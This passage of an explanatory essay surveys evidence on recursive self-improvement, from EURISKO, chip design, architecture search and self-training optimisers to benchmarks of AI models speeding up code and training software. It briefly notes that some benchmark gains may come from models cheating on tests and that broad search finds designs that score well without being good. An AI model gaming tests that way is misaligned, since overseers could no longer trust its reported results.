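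Heuristics were even harder to modify, because some were more than a page long from the start. Lenat spent years dividing them into smaller pieces, one for each slot, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to three. After that, small changes to heuristics began to produce useful new ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown therefore stress the "crucial and unique role of representation" in making discoveries.

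This solution has to be repeated as the program learns. On average, every seven new heuristics need one new kind of slot, or the pieces of code become too long again. EURISKO could invent slots, but it rarely did. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful slots. None of the heuristics was a powerful new tool for mathematics itself.

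Yudkowsky blamed a lack of "insight", meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people ignore most possibilities in a search. Lenat's explanation is more useful because it is specific about what went wrong and can be used to predict when it will happen again. It also suggests a difference between EURISKO and today's language models, which can often change a long program without breaking it. In 1984, Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge into a computer by hand.

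Of these three cases, EURISKO comes closest to a machine that improves its own methods. It changed some of the heuristics it used to find other heuristics, and later work used the changed versions. There is some evidence that this helped, but none that each improvement led to another for several rounds. Lenat also selected the results throughout.

### Computers that help to design computers

In 1971, Intel released the 4004, a processor with about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. Its engineers drew the circuits by hand. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, about 90 million times as many. That is 26 doublings in 53 years. This steady doubling, roughly every two years, is known as Moore's law.

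Nobody could draw a chip with 208 billion transistors by hand, so engineers describe what a circuit should do, and software converts the description into logic gates, places them, wires them together and simulates the result. This software runs on earlier chips, so each generation of computers helps to produce the next. Unlike EURISKO's self-improvement, this process has continued for half a century.

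It has also required more and more people. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured the increase in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They took the research spending of chip companies and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers, to estimate how many researchers the money could pay for. They then compared this number with the rate of progress:

research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip / number of researchers

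The growth rate stayed at about 35% a year, while the number of researchers grew by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of nearly 7% a year. The researchers' computers became far more powerful over the same period, but this did not make up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

This measure counts every doubling as equal progress, whether it adds 2,300 transistors or 100 billion. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher's productivity would have risen enormously. But counting doublings is appropriate here because the question for self-improvement is whether one doubling of computing power makes the next easier. Better computers may still have helped, since without them chip companies might have needed far more than 18 times as many researchers, or progress might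 have stopped.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Intel

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much computers helped engineers design new chips. He imagined limiting Intel's engineers to computers from 1998, or giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines but not copy them. If chip design were strongly recursive, progress should become much slower in the first case and much faster in the second. He guessed that the doubling time, which he put at 18 months, would change by about a month either way.

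A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed. He wrote that engineers relied on simulations to design chips and develop new manufacturing methods, and that with computers from ten years in the future, they could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. With computers from ten years in the past, they would have to be extremely cautious and try fewer new ideas. But he added that new manufacturing methods also require many physical experiments, most of which would take as long as before. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how much the work depended on simulating the physics.

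Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean either a loop in which each improvement encourages the next or accelerating growth, and that such a loop does not always produce accelerating growth. He also asked where Yudkowsky would draw the line between a large effect and a small one. Yudkowsky replied that one had to compare two versions of a system, such as Intel with old computers and Intel with new ones, rather than treat recursion as simply present or absent.

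Hanson's distinction fits the history of chips well. The loop exists, and Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated its strength, but it produced steady exponential growth rather than acceleration. The former Intel employee's account suggests that this was partly because engineers used their faster computers to design more complicated chips rather than to finish sooner. Chips became hundreds of times more complex, but design cycles, and therefore the generation time, stayed about the same length.

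### AI tools for chip design

AI now does some of the design work. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to arrange the large components of a chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts, who could need months. Google used AlphaChip to help design its TPUs, the chips it uses to train its AI models.

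The claim is controversial. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested their own version of the method in 2023 and found that older techniques often did better. Google's researchers replied that the test left out the system's training on earlier chips and used much less computing power. Neither side's results settle how much AlphaChip would help other companies.

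In 2024, Google published figures for AlphaChip's work on three successive types of TPU. AlphaChip arranged 10 sections of the first, 15 of the second and 25 of the third, and made the wires in these sections shorter than in the engineers' own layouts by an average of 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% respectively. It seems to have improved from one generation to the next, as it should if training on more layouts helps. But Google's staff were also developing the system, and the figures don't separate their contribution from any benefit of running it on better chips. A 6% reduction in wire length is also much less than a 6% improvement in the whole chip.

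AI has also designed smaller parts of chips. Nvidia's PrefixRL learned to design arithmetic circuits, and one of its circuits for adding numbers was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from standard software. Nvidia's Hopper processor, released in 2022, contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and that the chip's designers had checked and accepted their removal.

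These examples complete a loop. AI trained on one generation of chips has improved parts of the next, which companies then use to train new AI. In 2025, Mirhoseini and Goldie founded Ricursive Intelligence to make this loop faster. Faster design would shorten only part of the loop, because a factory usually needs several months to make the first chips from a finished design, and building a new factory takes years.

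Chip design meets the three conditions better than compilers or EURISKO if the whole industry counts as the improver. The industry has changed its tools many times, later generations have inherited them, and modern chips would be impossible without them. But the industry also includes the researchers, whose number had to grow 18-fold to keep progress at the same pace. If only the computers and their software count as the improver, the evidence of self-improvement over several rounds is still limited to components such as wire layouts and adding circuits.

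## Whether a system that learns can redesign its own architecture

Compilers and EURISKO started from techniques that people had written down. In machine learning, training finds the solution without anyone writing it down, so one could argue that machines should also be able to find better designs for themselves.

1. Learning is a mechanical process that improves a system. It needs only something to vary and a score that ranks the variations.
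2. Architectures and learning rules are also things that a computer can store as code, vary and score.
3. So a process like learning can improve architectures and learning rules.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that such improvement is possible, not that it takes a practical amount of compute. Ordinary training can use a gradient for every weight. Designs have no gradients, so a search over architectures may have to train an entire network to score one design. Even a practical search might find one better design and then stop, since the premises don't imply that each better design makes the next search more productive.

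The argument also leaves open what does the improving. Learning to recognise cats does not teach a network how to design networks. A process outside the network, called the outer loop, has to propose changes to it, score them and keep the good ones.

### How learning can guide evolution

In nature, the outer loop is natural selection. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could influence it, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. If some animals can learn a useful skill, those born with part of it learn the rest sooner and leave more offspring. After many generations, the whole skill may be inborn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

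In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested the idea with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly, which is true of just one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations. A gene for each connection can set it correctly, set it wrongly or leave it open. At the start, a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter wrong and half open.

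An organism learns by guessing. It tries random settings for its open connections up to 1,000 times and stops if it hits the right combination. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the rule for its fitness, which determines its chance of becoming a parent:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000)

Here g is the number of guesses the organism needed. An organism born with all 20 connections correct has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1.

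Without learning, an organism with 19 of its 20 connections correct does no better than one with none correct, so selection can't favour partly correct designs. With learning, an organism that has ten correct connections and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to try, and about a 62% chance of finding the right one in 1,000 guesses. An organism with fifteen correct and five open needs about 32 guesses on average, which gives it a fitness of about 19.4. Selection can therefore favour organisms that are close to the right design. Offspring inherit their parents' genes but not the settings their parents found by guessing, so they have to find those settings again.

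*How to Shift Bias* reports that the average fitness of the population of 1,000 organisms reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning. The run produced only 50,000 organisms to search a million combinations, but together the organisms could make up to a million guesses in every generation. Learning moved much of the work of searching from births to guesses, which take far fewer resources, but it did not remove that work.

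Fontanari and Santos object that the original run showed only that learning spreads. Many connections were still open at the end, because an organism can fill in the last few so quickly that inheriting them brings almost no advantage. They ran the simulation until all the organisms were genetically identical. The complete design became inborn in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate the chance without learning at about one in ten million. But if nearly half of the genes are correct at the start and few are open, learning makes the inborn design less likely. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) goes further and calls the supposed acceleration of evolution an illusion.

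The simulation supports the claim that a learner's design can improve, but selection, rather than the learner, changes the design. The learner's guesses help by giving selection a more informative score. The gains do not grow, and the process reaches a fixed point when an organism has all 20 connections inborn and nothing left to learn. Hinton and Nowlan add in a footnote that learning can help only if an organism can recognise success. In their simulation, the programmers supplied that ability.

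### What a brain can change about itself

A brain changes more of its own structure than an ordinary neural network does. Experience strengthens and weakens the connections between neurons, and also creates and removes them. In people blind from an early age, parts of the brain that normally process vision take part in reading Braille. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual part do.

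In machine learning terms, the way a brain learns falls between changing weights and changing the architecture. Experience changes some of the wiring, but genes mostly determine the types of cell, the broad layout of the brain and the chemistry of learning. Even the learning rule is somewhat flexible, since a connection's past activity affects how easily it changes later, an effect neuroscientists call metaplasticity. This too seems to operate within inherited limits, because a lifetime of learning does not give anyone a new kind of neuron or a new mechanism for strengthening connections. Children do not inherit the changes that experience makes to their parents' brains.

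Plasticity therefore shows that a learning system can rearrange much of its own structure, but not that the rearranged brain keeps getting better at rearranging itself.

### Searching for architectures

Engineers can score designs much faster than evolution can. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others that classify images. These networks use filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. For each layer, the controller chose the filters' height, width and number from four options each. That makes 64 possibilities per layer, or about 10^27 for a 15-layer network, before counting the connections that skip layers.

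In each cycle of the search, the controller proposed a design, and the system trained a network of that design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The system scored the design by the network's accuracy on photographs kept out of its training, then adjusted the controller's weights to make high-scoring choices more likely.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks this way, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The training took two weeks according to one survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), and 28 days according to another, *AutoML* (2019), so it used somewhere between 11,000 and 22,000 GPU-days.

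The search's own best design made errors on 4.47% of test images, and the researchers reduced this to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. A similar network designed by people had an error rate of 3.74%, and another human design reached 3.46% using a technique that the search did not include.

A second, more impressive search looked for a better recurrent cell, a component that carries information from one word to the next in a language model, in a space of about 6 × 10^16 possible cells. The best cell it found reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from the previous best of 66.0 to 62.4. The cell also worked on tasks it hadn't been selected for. It improved predictions of individual letters and, without retuning, raised a translation system's score by 0.5 points on the standard BLEU scale.

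The controller was made of older recurrent cells. Zoph and Le could have rebuilt it with the new cell and run the search again, a small round of recursive self-improvement, but they report no such experiment. The controller's weights changed as it learned to search, but its architecture stayed the same.

It was also unclear how much such controllers contributed. Zoph and Le had found that theirs beat random search. But Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tried a better version of random search, which stops training unpromising networks early. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On language the two were also nearly equal, with perplexities of 56.4 and 56.3. DARTS, another method, still did better than this random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.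 Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on architecture search and found that none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly.

If random choices do nearly as well as a clever search, most of the options must be fairly good, and the people who chose those options deserve much of the credit. People also reduced the computation the search requires. ENAS needed only about ten hours on one GPU because its candidate networks shared weights instead of each being trained from scratch, an idea that came from its designers rather than from an architecture search.

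### Starting from basic arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues tried to remove most of this human help. They represented a learning algorithm as a program with one part to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. The search could fill these parts with any sequence of operations from a set of 65, nearly all of them familiar from high school math. It had no ready-made layers and no built-in method for calculating slopes.

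The search began with empty programs. It scored each program on how accurately it could tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and trucks, after training on examples. In each cycle, the search picked the highest-scoring program from a small random sample, copied it with a random change, and removed the oldest program from the population.

Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million matched a standard method. On slightly harder problems, random search found nothing, but evolution still worked because it could build on partial successes. In one experiment with a restricted set of operations, evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change.

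The main experiment allowed more operations and ran on about 10,000 processor cores for five days. Each core could test thousands of programs a second, because each image was reduced to a few numbers. The best program was 84.06% accurate on the full-size images, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network designed by people. It also beat that network on three other image collections, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. The search had independently found several techniques that researchers already used, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training.

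AutoML-Zero is good evidence that a search can discover a learning rule as well as an architecture. But the two-layer network it was compared with was a weak competitor by 2020. The evolved program could not use convolution, the sliding of filters across an image, because the search space had no practical way to express it. When Real and colleagues moved evolved programs to new tasks, they sometimes had to find lines that worked only by coincidence and rewrite them by hand. They mention EURISKO as a forerunner but say they dropped its requirement that programs improve themselves, and the search method stayed the same throughout.

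### Optimisers that train themselves

An optimiser is the part of a learning rule that sets how far to move each weight. It is usually a short formula designed by people, such as Adam. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network, whose own weights must be trained by another optimiser. The obvious next step is to have the learned optimiser train its own weights.

Researchers at Google did this in two stages. In 2020, they used a finished learned optimiser to train new ones from scratch. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) compares this to a compiler that compiles itself. Metz, Freeman and colleagues then removed the hand-designed optimiser altogether in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021).

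1. They started with ten learned optimisers whose weights were random, and which were therefore almost useless.
2. Each optimiser practised on a wide range of tasks, such as training networks to classify images or predict text. An optimiser from the same population adjusted its weights according to how well it did.
3. About every three hours, the system compared two optimisers on 100 tasks and copied the better one, together with a record of which optimiser had been training it. It sometimes switched to a different trainer at random.

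The optimisers improved little for days, until some became good enough to train the others properly and progress sped up. After ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, the population did better on its training tasks than Adam, even when Adam used the best step size for each task. Metz and colleagues call the result a "positive feedback loop".

This is the clearest case so far of a machine that meets all three conditions. The optimisers changed the mechanism that improves optimisers, and later rounds inherited the change and became faster because of it. A random optimiser can hardly train anything, so the later speed must have come largely from the better optimisers.

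However, the population started from scratch, and most of its acceleration came while it was catching up with what human designers had already achieved. Metz and colleagues do not compare it with a similar population trained by Adam, which might have caught up sooner. They also do not show that the optimiser kept improving itself after it overtook Adam. Its architecture never changed, so its improvement would probably stop once its weights were about as good as that architecture allows.

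The gains also have to carry over to new tasks. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) explains that few people had adopted learned optimisers because they could fail completely in training runs longer than the ones they had been trained on. The paper presents a more stable version that avoids much of this problem, but the researchers achieved this by changing the optimiser's design themselves.

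### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Metz and colleagues used separate copies of an optimiser to train one another. Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, proposed in the early 1990s that one network could both do a task and change its own weights. Kazuki Irie, Schmidhuber and colleagues built a modern version in 2022. All its weights are in one table of numbers, W. When an input x arrives, multiplying it by W gives four results: an answer y, two lists of numbers k and q, and a step size β. The network then changes W as follows:

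new W = old W + β × (Wq − Wk) ⊗ k

The symbol ⊗ combines two lists into a table of their products. In effect, the network replaces what W currently returns for k with what W returns for q. Because W also produces k, q and β, each change to W affects how the network changes itself next.

The network performed about as well as comparable designs at simple video games and at learning new image categories from a few examples. This makes the idea practical on a small scale, but the network did not produce runaway improvement. Ordinary training with a human-designed optimiser first had to find starting weights from which the network's changes to itself were useful. The network then rewrote its weights as it processed a sequence of inputs, but the formula for rewriting them stayed the same. As with compilers, self-reference alone is therefore not enough to produce growing gains.

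### A learning rule for games

The strongest result so far for a discovered learning rule comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for a complete rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The search used only toy problems, but agents using the resulting rule could also learn to play Atari video games, though not as well as agents using the best human-designed rules.

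Five years later, many of the same researchers at Google DeepMind closed that gap in a *Nature* paper, which they also describe on a project page (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*). An agent outputs its choice of action and some extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, which is the learning rule, takes these outputs and the rewards that follow, and calculates what the outputs should have been. Training then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The outer loop trains many agents in many games and adjusts the second network so that the agents earn more reward.

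The search can find any rule that this second network can express, including rules nobody has thought of. It scores rules by reward, and it takes a lot of computation because every adjustment to the rule depends on agents that are learning to play. Some of the extra predictions came to track upcoming events that matter to the agent, such as a large reward.

According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule published in *Nature* scored 13.86 on Atari, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This was higher than any earlier rule designed by people. The rule also worked on games not used to discover it, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A second rule, discovered using a wider variety of games, performed even better.

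This is more than AutoML-Zero achieved, because the discovered rule beat the best human designs in its field and transferred to new problems. But its performance improved with wider training because people added more games and computers. The agents it trains play games and do not look for learning rules. The outer loop still used a conventional, human-designed method to adjust the second network.

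### Language models as designers

Until recently, most searches varied designs at random or with a small controller whose only information was the scores of its earlier designs. A language model can propose changes based on decades of published research. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a 2025 preprint by Yixiu Liu and colleagues, describes ASI-Arch, a system that used language models to suggest new architectures, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results.

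The system searched for variations on linear attention, which needs less computation than the mechanism a transformer normally uses to relate words to each other. Each design's score combined its training error, its results on standard tests and a rating from another language model. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 GPU-hours (830 GPU-days), the system had found 106 architectures that its developers counted as better than earlier ones. That was less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of GPU time for Zoph and Le, although chips had also become much faster. The gains were small, and the networks had at most a few hundred million weights, while leading models had hundreds of billions or more. Designs that work well at a small scale often lose their advantage at a large one.

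Liu and colleagues reported that the number of discoveries grew roughly linearly with computing time, and presented this as a scaling law for scientific discovery. If that is right, the last discoveries took about as much computing as the first. It is encouraging that the search remained productive, but there was no reason for it to become more productive, because the language models that ran it did not use the new architectures.

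Researchers have applied the same approach to learning rules in papers such as *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) and *RLDISCOVER* (October 2026). In *RLDISCOVER*, language models edit the code of three well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms. It saves computing time by giving each new version a short trial and giving more time to the promising ones. Some evolved versions completed tasks that the original algorithm could not, and some of the changes also helped on other tasks. Separate searches repeatedly arrived at similar changes, so they are less likely to be flukes.

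It is hard to say how much better language models are at this than older methods. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a "severe lack of comparison" between ways of discovering learning rules. Language models do make the search space much larger, because they can edit long programs without breaking them. They could also search for better training code for language models, but neither ASI-Arch nor *RLDISCOVER* did this.

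### The outermost loop

In all these searches, people wrote the outer loop, chose what it could change and decided what counted as better. Metz and colleagues came closest to an exception, but they still selected the tasks, the architecture and the procedure for comparing optimisers. Someone could automate these choices by adding another loop, such as one that searches for better ways to compare optimisers. But that loop would also need a score and a search space, so each added loop seems to leave something for people to decide.

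The regress has to end, but not necessarily with a person. Natural selection had no designer, and its measure of success is which organisms leave offspring. A program can also end the regress if it can change its own outer loop, as the Gödel machine can. Even such a program needs initial code and some standard for judging the first change.

A fixed outer loop is also less restrictive than it may seem. The formula for training a network is fixed and very simple, yet it has produced models that can write software, just as natural selection has produced brains. The fixed part matters only if it limits progress. The search space clearly limited Zoph and Le, but it hardly limits a system that can rewrite any part of its training code. The score remains a serious limit, because a larger space also contains more designs that score well without being good. Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated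 self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker can verify the results and weakest where a system has to judge itself.

### Does self-improvement require self-knowledge?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest a different limit. They begin with von Neumann's idea of a critical size, below which automata can build only simpler automata. His solution was a machine that contains a description of itself. The machine follows this description to build a new machine, then copies the description into it.

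Software can do the same. A result from 1938 by the logician Stephen Kleene, the second recursion theorem, implies that one can write a program that obtains its own complete source code and does any computable thing with it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that improves itself in three steps:

1. It simulates its own code for a limited number of steps.
2. It evaluates the result.
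3. It produces a modified version of the code, which then does the same.

They call the ability to simulate oneself in this way introspection. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it starts with this ability. They expect that below this "introspection threshold", errors will build up and progress will stall.

No one has shown that today's language models have enough information about themselves to redesign their own architecture. A model can often predict whether it can answer a question correctly, but studies disagree about whether it has special access to its own workings or just infers them, as an outsider could. It also has far too many weights to fit in the text it can read at one time. Agents that edit their own scaffold can inspect only part of themselves, because they cannot access the model inside it.

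Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program, but this does not guarantee that any of the changes are improvements. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, so a program above the threshold would still need a good way to test its changes. They present their conclusion about current models as an assessment of the evidence, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

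The conjecture's main weakness is that it applies only to a self-contained system that deliberately changes every part of itself. Natural selection has kept improving organisms for billions of years without a model of itself. The optimisers in Metz and colleagues' experiment became better at training themselves by practising on similar tasks, also without simulating themselves.

A language model may also need less self-knowledge than Zhang and colleagues suppose. They allow a system's description of itself to be shorter than a full list of its weights. A model's training code and data are such a description, since running the code on the data produces the weights, or at least very similar ones. The code is text that a model can read and edit, so the model has something like von Neumann's blueprint without being able to look inside itself. But predicting what a change to the blueprint will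 do takes a lot of compute. The model can train small models to find out, as human researchers do, but a reliable answer may require a full training run.

*Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a New Savanna blog post consisting mostly of a chatbot's answers, objects more broadly that a system can never see itself from outside, as a programmer sees code, and compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But Kleene's theorem shows that a program can have access to its own complete source code. Gödel's theorem is a problem for a Gödel machine, which needs proofs, but it does not stop a system from building a changed copy of itself and measuring whether the copy does better.

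## How well current models improve existing software

A system that builds a changed copy of itself and measures the result has to be a good programmer, however much it knows about its own workings. Some sceptics therefore argue that a model that can't speed up an ordinary program won't improve the program that builds it.

Speed is convenient to test because a computer can check the result. The model receives a working program and an example of something the program does slowly. It may rewrite the code in any way that still passes the program's tests, and a timer shows whether the new version is faster.

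### Speeding up ordinary programs

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 tasks from the histories of ten software projects. Each task is based on a change in which an expert made part of the project much faster. The model gets the code from before that change and succeeds if its version passes the correctness checks and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up.

One task was to speed up how Pillow, a Python image library, counts the pictures in a multi-page TIFF file. The old code loaded every picture, and its running time grew with the square of the number of pictures. Shetty and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a routine that follows the file's internal pointers from one picture to the next without loading any of them. The running time then grew in proportion to the number of pictures, and the program ran about 4.2 times faster.

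Such successes were rare when GSO appeared in May 2025. The best model, Claude 4, solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, and GPT-4o solved none. Models tended to avoid languages such as C, which programmers use for the code that most needs to be fast. Even with ten attempts at each task, o4-mini solved 21% of those that needed only Python and 4% of the rest. In another Pillow task, the expert had rewritten the calculation by hand, while o4-mini just switched on some compiler optimisations, although the project already used an optimised build.

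Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter update, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2% in 2026. Part of this rise may come from cheating, or from newer models being trained on some of the experts' changes, which are public, rather than from better engineering. GSO publishes a separate score adjusted for cheating.

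A larger benchmark gives a lower estimate. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, took 498 tasks from nine Python projects. The model has to work out for itself which of a project's tests are relevant, and its score is a ratio:

speed-up ratio = model's speed-up / expert's speed-up

If the expert made the code 5 times faster and the model makes it 1.2 times faster, the ratio of the model's speedup to the expert's is 0.24. The best models averaged about 0.15 when the benchmark launched in November 2025. The revised paper from 2026 gives 0.225 for Claude Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis lists a score of 34.8 for MiniMax M3, which presumably means a ratio of 0.348, but the model's developer ran that test itself.

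These averages are lower than ordinary averages would be because Ma and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives low values a lot of weight. Suppose a model matches the expert on half the tasks and fails to speed up the code on the other half, where the expert made it ten times faster. Its ratios are 1 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.55, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. A model can therefore get a low score despite many good results. However, Ma and colleagues found that most of the edits that passed the tests produced slower code than the expert's.

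Three other benchmarks from 2025 had similarly modest results at launch.

- *SWE-Perf* (2025) has 140 tasks and tells the model which functions to optimise. The best system, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improved running times by 2.3% on average, compared with 10.9% for experts. LLM Stats had just one entry in June 2026, a self-reported 3.1% for MiniMax M2.1, so it shows little about the leading models.
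- AlgoTune, by Ofir Press and colleagues, has 154 mathematical tasks, such as compressing data or solving equations. The starting point is usually a function from a popular library. The best models made these functions about 1.7 times faster on average, mostly by switching to a faster library or compiling the code, and hardly ever by finding a new algorithm.
- KernelBench, by Anne Ouyang and colleagues, has 250 tasks that involve writing kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on a GPU. The best models at launch matched PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning, in fewer than 20% of cases. A harder test from 2026, KernelBench-Hard, has nine problems and measures how close a kernel comes to the chip's theoretical maximum speed. MiniMax M3 scored 28.8%, again by its developer's account, but this is on a different scale.

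Tests from late 2026 disagree about how good the newest models are. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested models on 18 tasks that involved optimising code over many steps. Claude Opus 5.5 typically made the code about five times faster and GPT-6 Astra about four times, and more than 90% of their steps left it working correctly. In *Is manual software optimization a thing of the past?*, Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar (2026) gave an AI agent three kinds of scientific software, including programs that people had already optimised extensively. They argue that manual optimisation may be a thing of the past for well-defined problems with checkable answers.

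*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is much less positive. To succeed, a model had to make the program run faster on every test workload, by more than random variation could explain. Six recent models succeeded in 25.6% to 40.0% of attempts at the 60 tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at 30.6%. Human experts' solutions passed every time and made the programs 1.84 times faster on average, compared with 1.08 to 1.15 times for the models. About 41% of the models' submissions worked correctly but were not reliably faster, and nearly half of those were slower than the original.

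Much of the trouble came from poor measurement. The models often relied on small timing tests that did not reflect how the program would be used. When Wang and colleagues gave the models proper timing results and let them revise their code, the success rate rose from 16% to 40%.

The sceptics' premise no longer holds, though it was a fair description of models in early 2025. Leading models can speed up ordinary programs, sometimes as much as experts do, though not dependably. An automated search can succeed despite many failures if each attempt uses few resources and the test is reliable. Claude Opus 5, for example, succeeded in 34% of single attempts on FrontierRefactor but solved 52% of the tasks at least once in three attempts.

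### Code that trains and runs AI

The programs that matter most for self-improvement are those that train or run models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began improving some of these programs before its announcement in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Alexander Novikov and colleagues, describes how the system works.

1. Engineers mark the part of a program that may change. They also write an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and gives it a score.
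2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a database and shows them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini models. The models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many of the ideas, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better suggestions.
3. The evaluator tests the new versions. It can start with cheap tests, so that hopeless versions do not waste computing time.
4. AlphaEvolve adds promising versions to the database. It deliberately keeps some variety, because a version with a mediocre score may lead to a better one later.

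One of the programs was a kernel that multiplies matrices, or tables of numbers, during Gemini's training. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix. Google's engineers had written rules for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve found rules that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. This kind of optimisation had taken engineers months, and now took days.

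AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for transformer attention by 32.5% and found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. In November 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors reported using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The method is useful for a wide range of problems, as long as someone can write an evaluator for them.

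Anthropic reports a much larger speed-up on a smaller program. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model on a fixed task, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

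A 52-fold speed-up means that at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Training code that experts have refined for years will not contain so much waste. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is less clear, because it does not show how far a skilled person would get in a week or a month.

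The starting point can also be artificially low when a model writes the first version itself. The Chinese company MiniMax asked its M3 model to write a fast matrix-multiplication kernel for an Nvidia GPU, without an existing fast version to copy. M3 worked for about 24 hours and submitted 147 versions. The final kernel was 9.4 times faster than the first, mainly because the first reached only 7.6% of the chip's theoretical maximum speed. The final one reached 71.3%, so even a perfect kernel would be only about 1.4 times faster. M3's ability to keep improving the kernel is more impressive than the size of the speedup. Its best version was the 145th, whereas most other models stopped making progress within 30 submissions.

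Researchers can also compare models with a public record of human improvements. In the nanoGPT speedruns, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight GPUs. They cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to less than three minutes in 2025. Bingchen Zhao and colleagues turned 19 of these records into tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). An AI agent receives the code behind one record and tries to make it as fast as the next. It is scored by the share of the human gain that it recovers:

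share recovered = time saved by the agent / time saved by the next human record

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered half of the gain. The agents of 2025 struggled to recover the gains, even when Zhao and colleagues described the improvement to them in detail.

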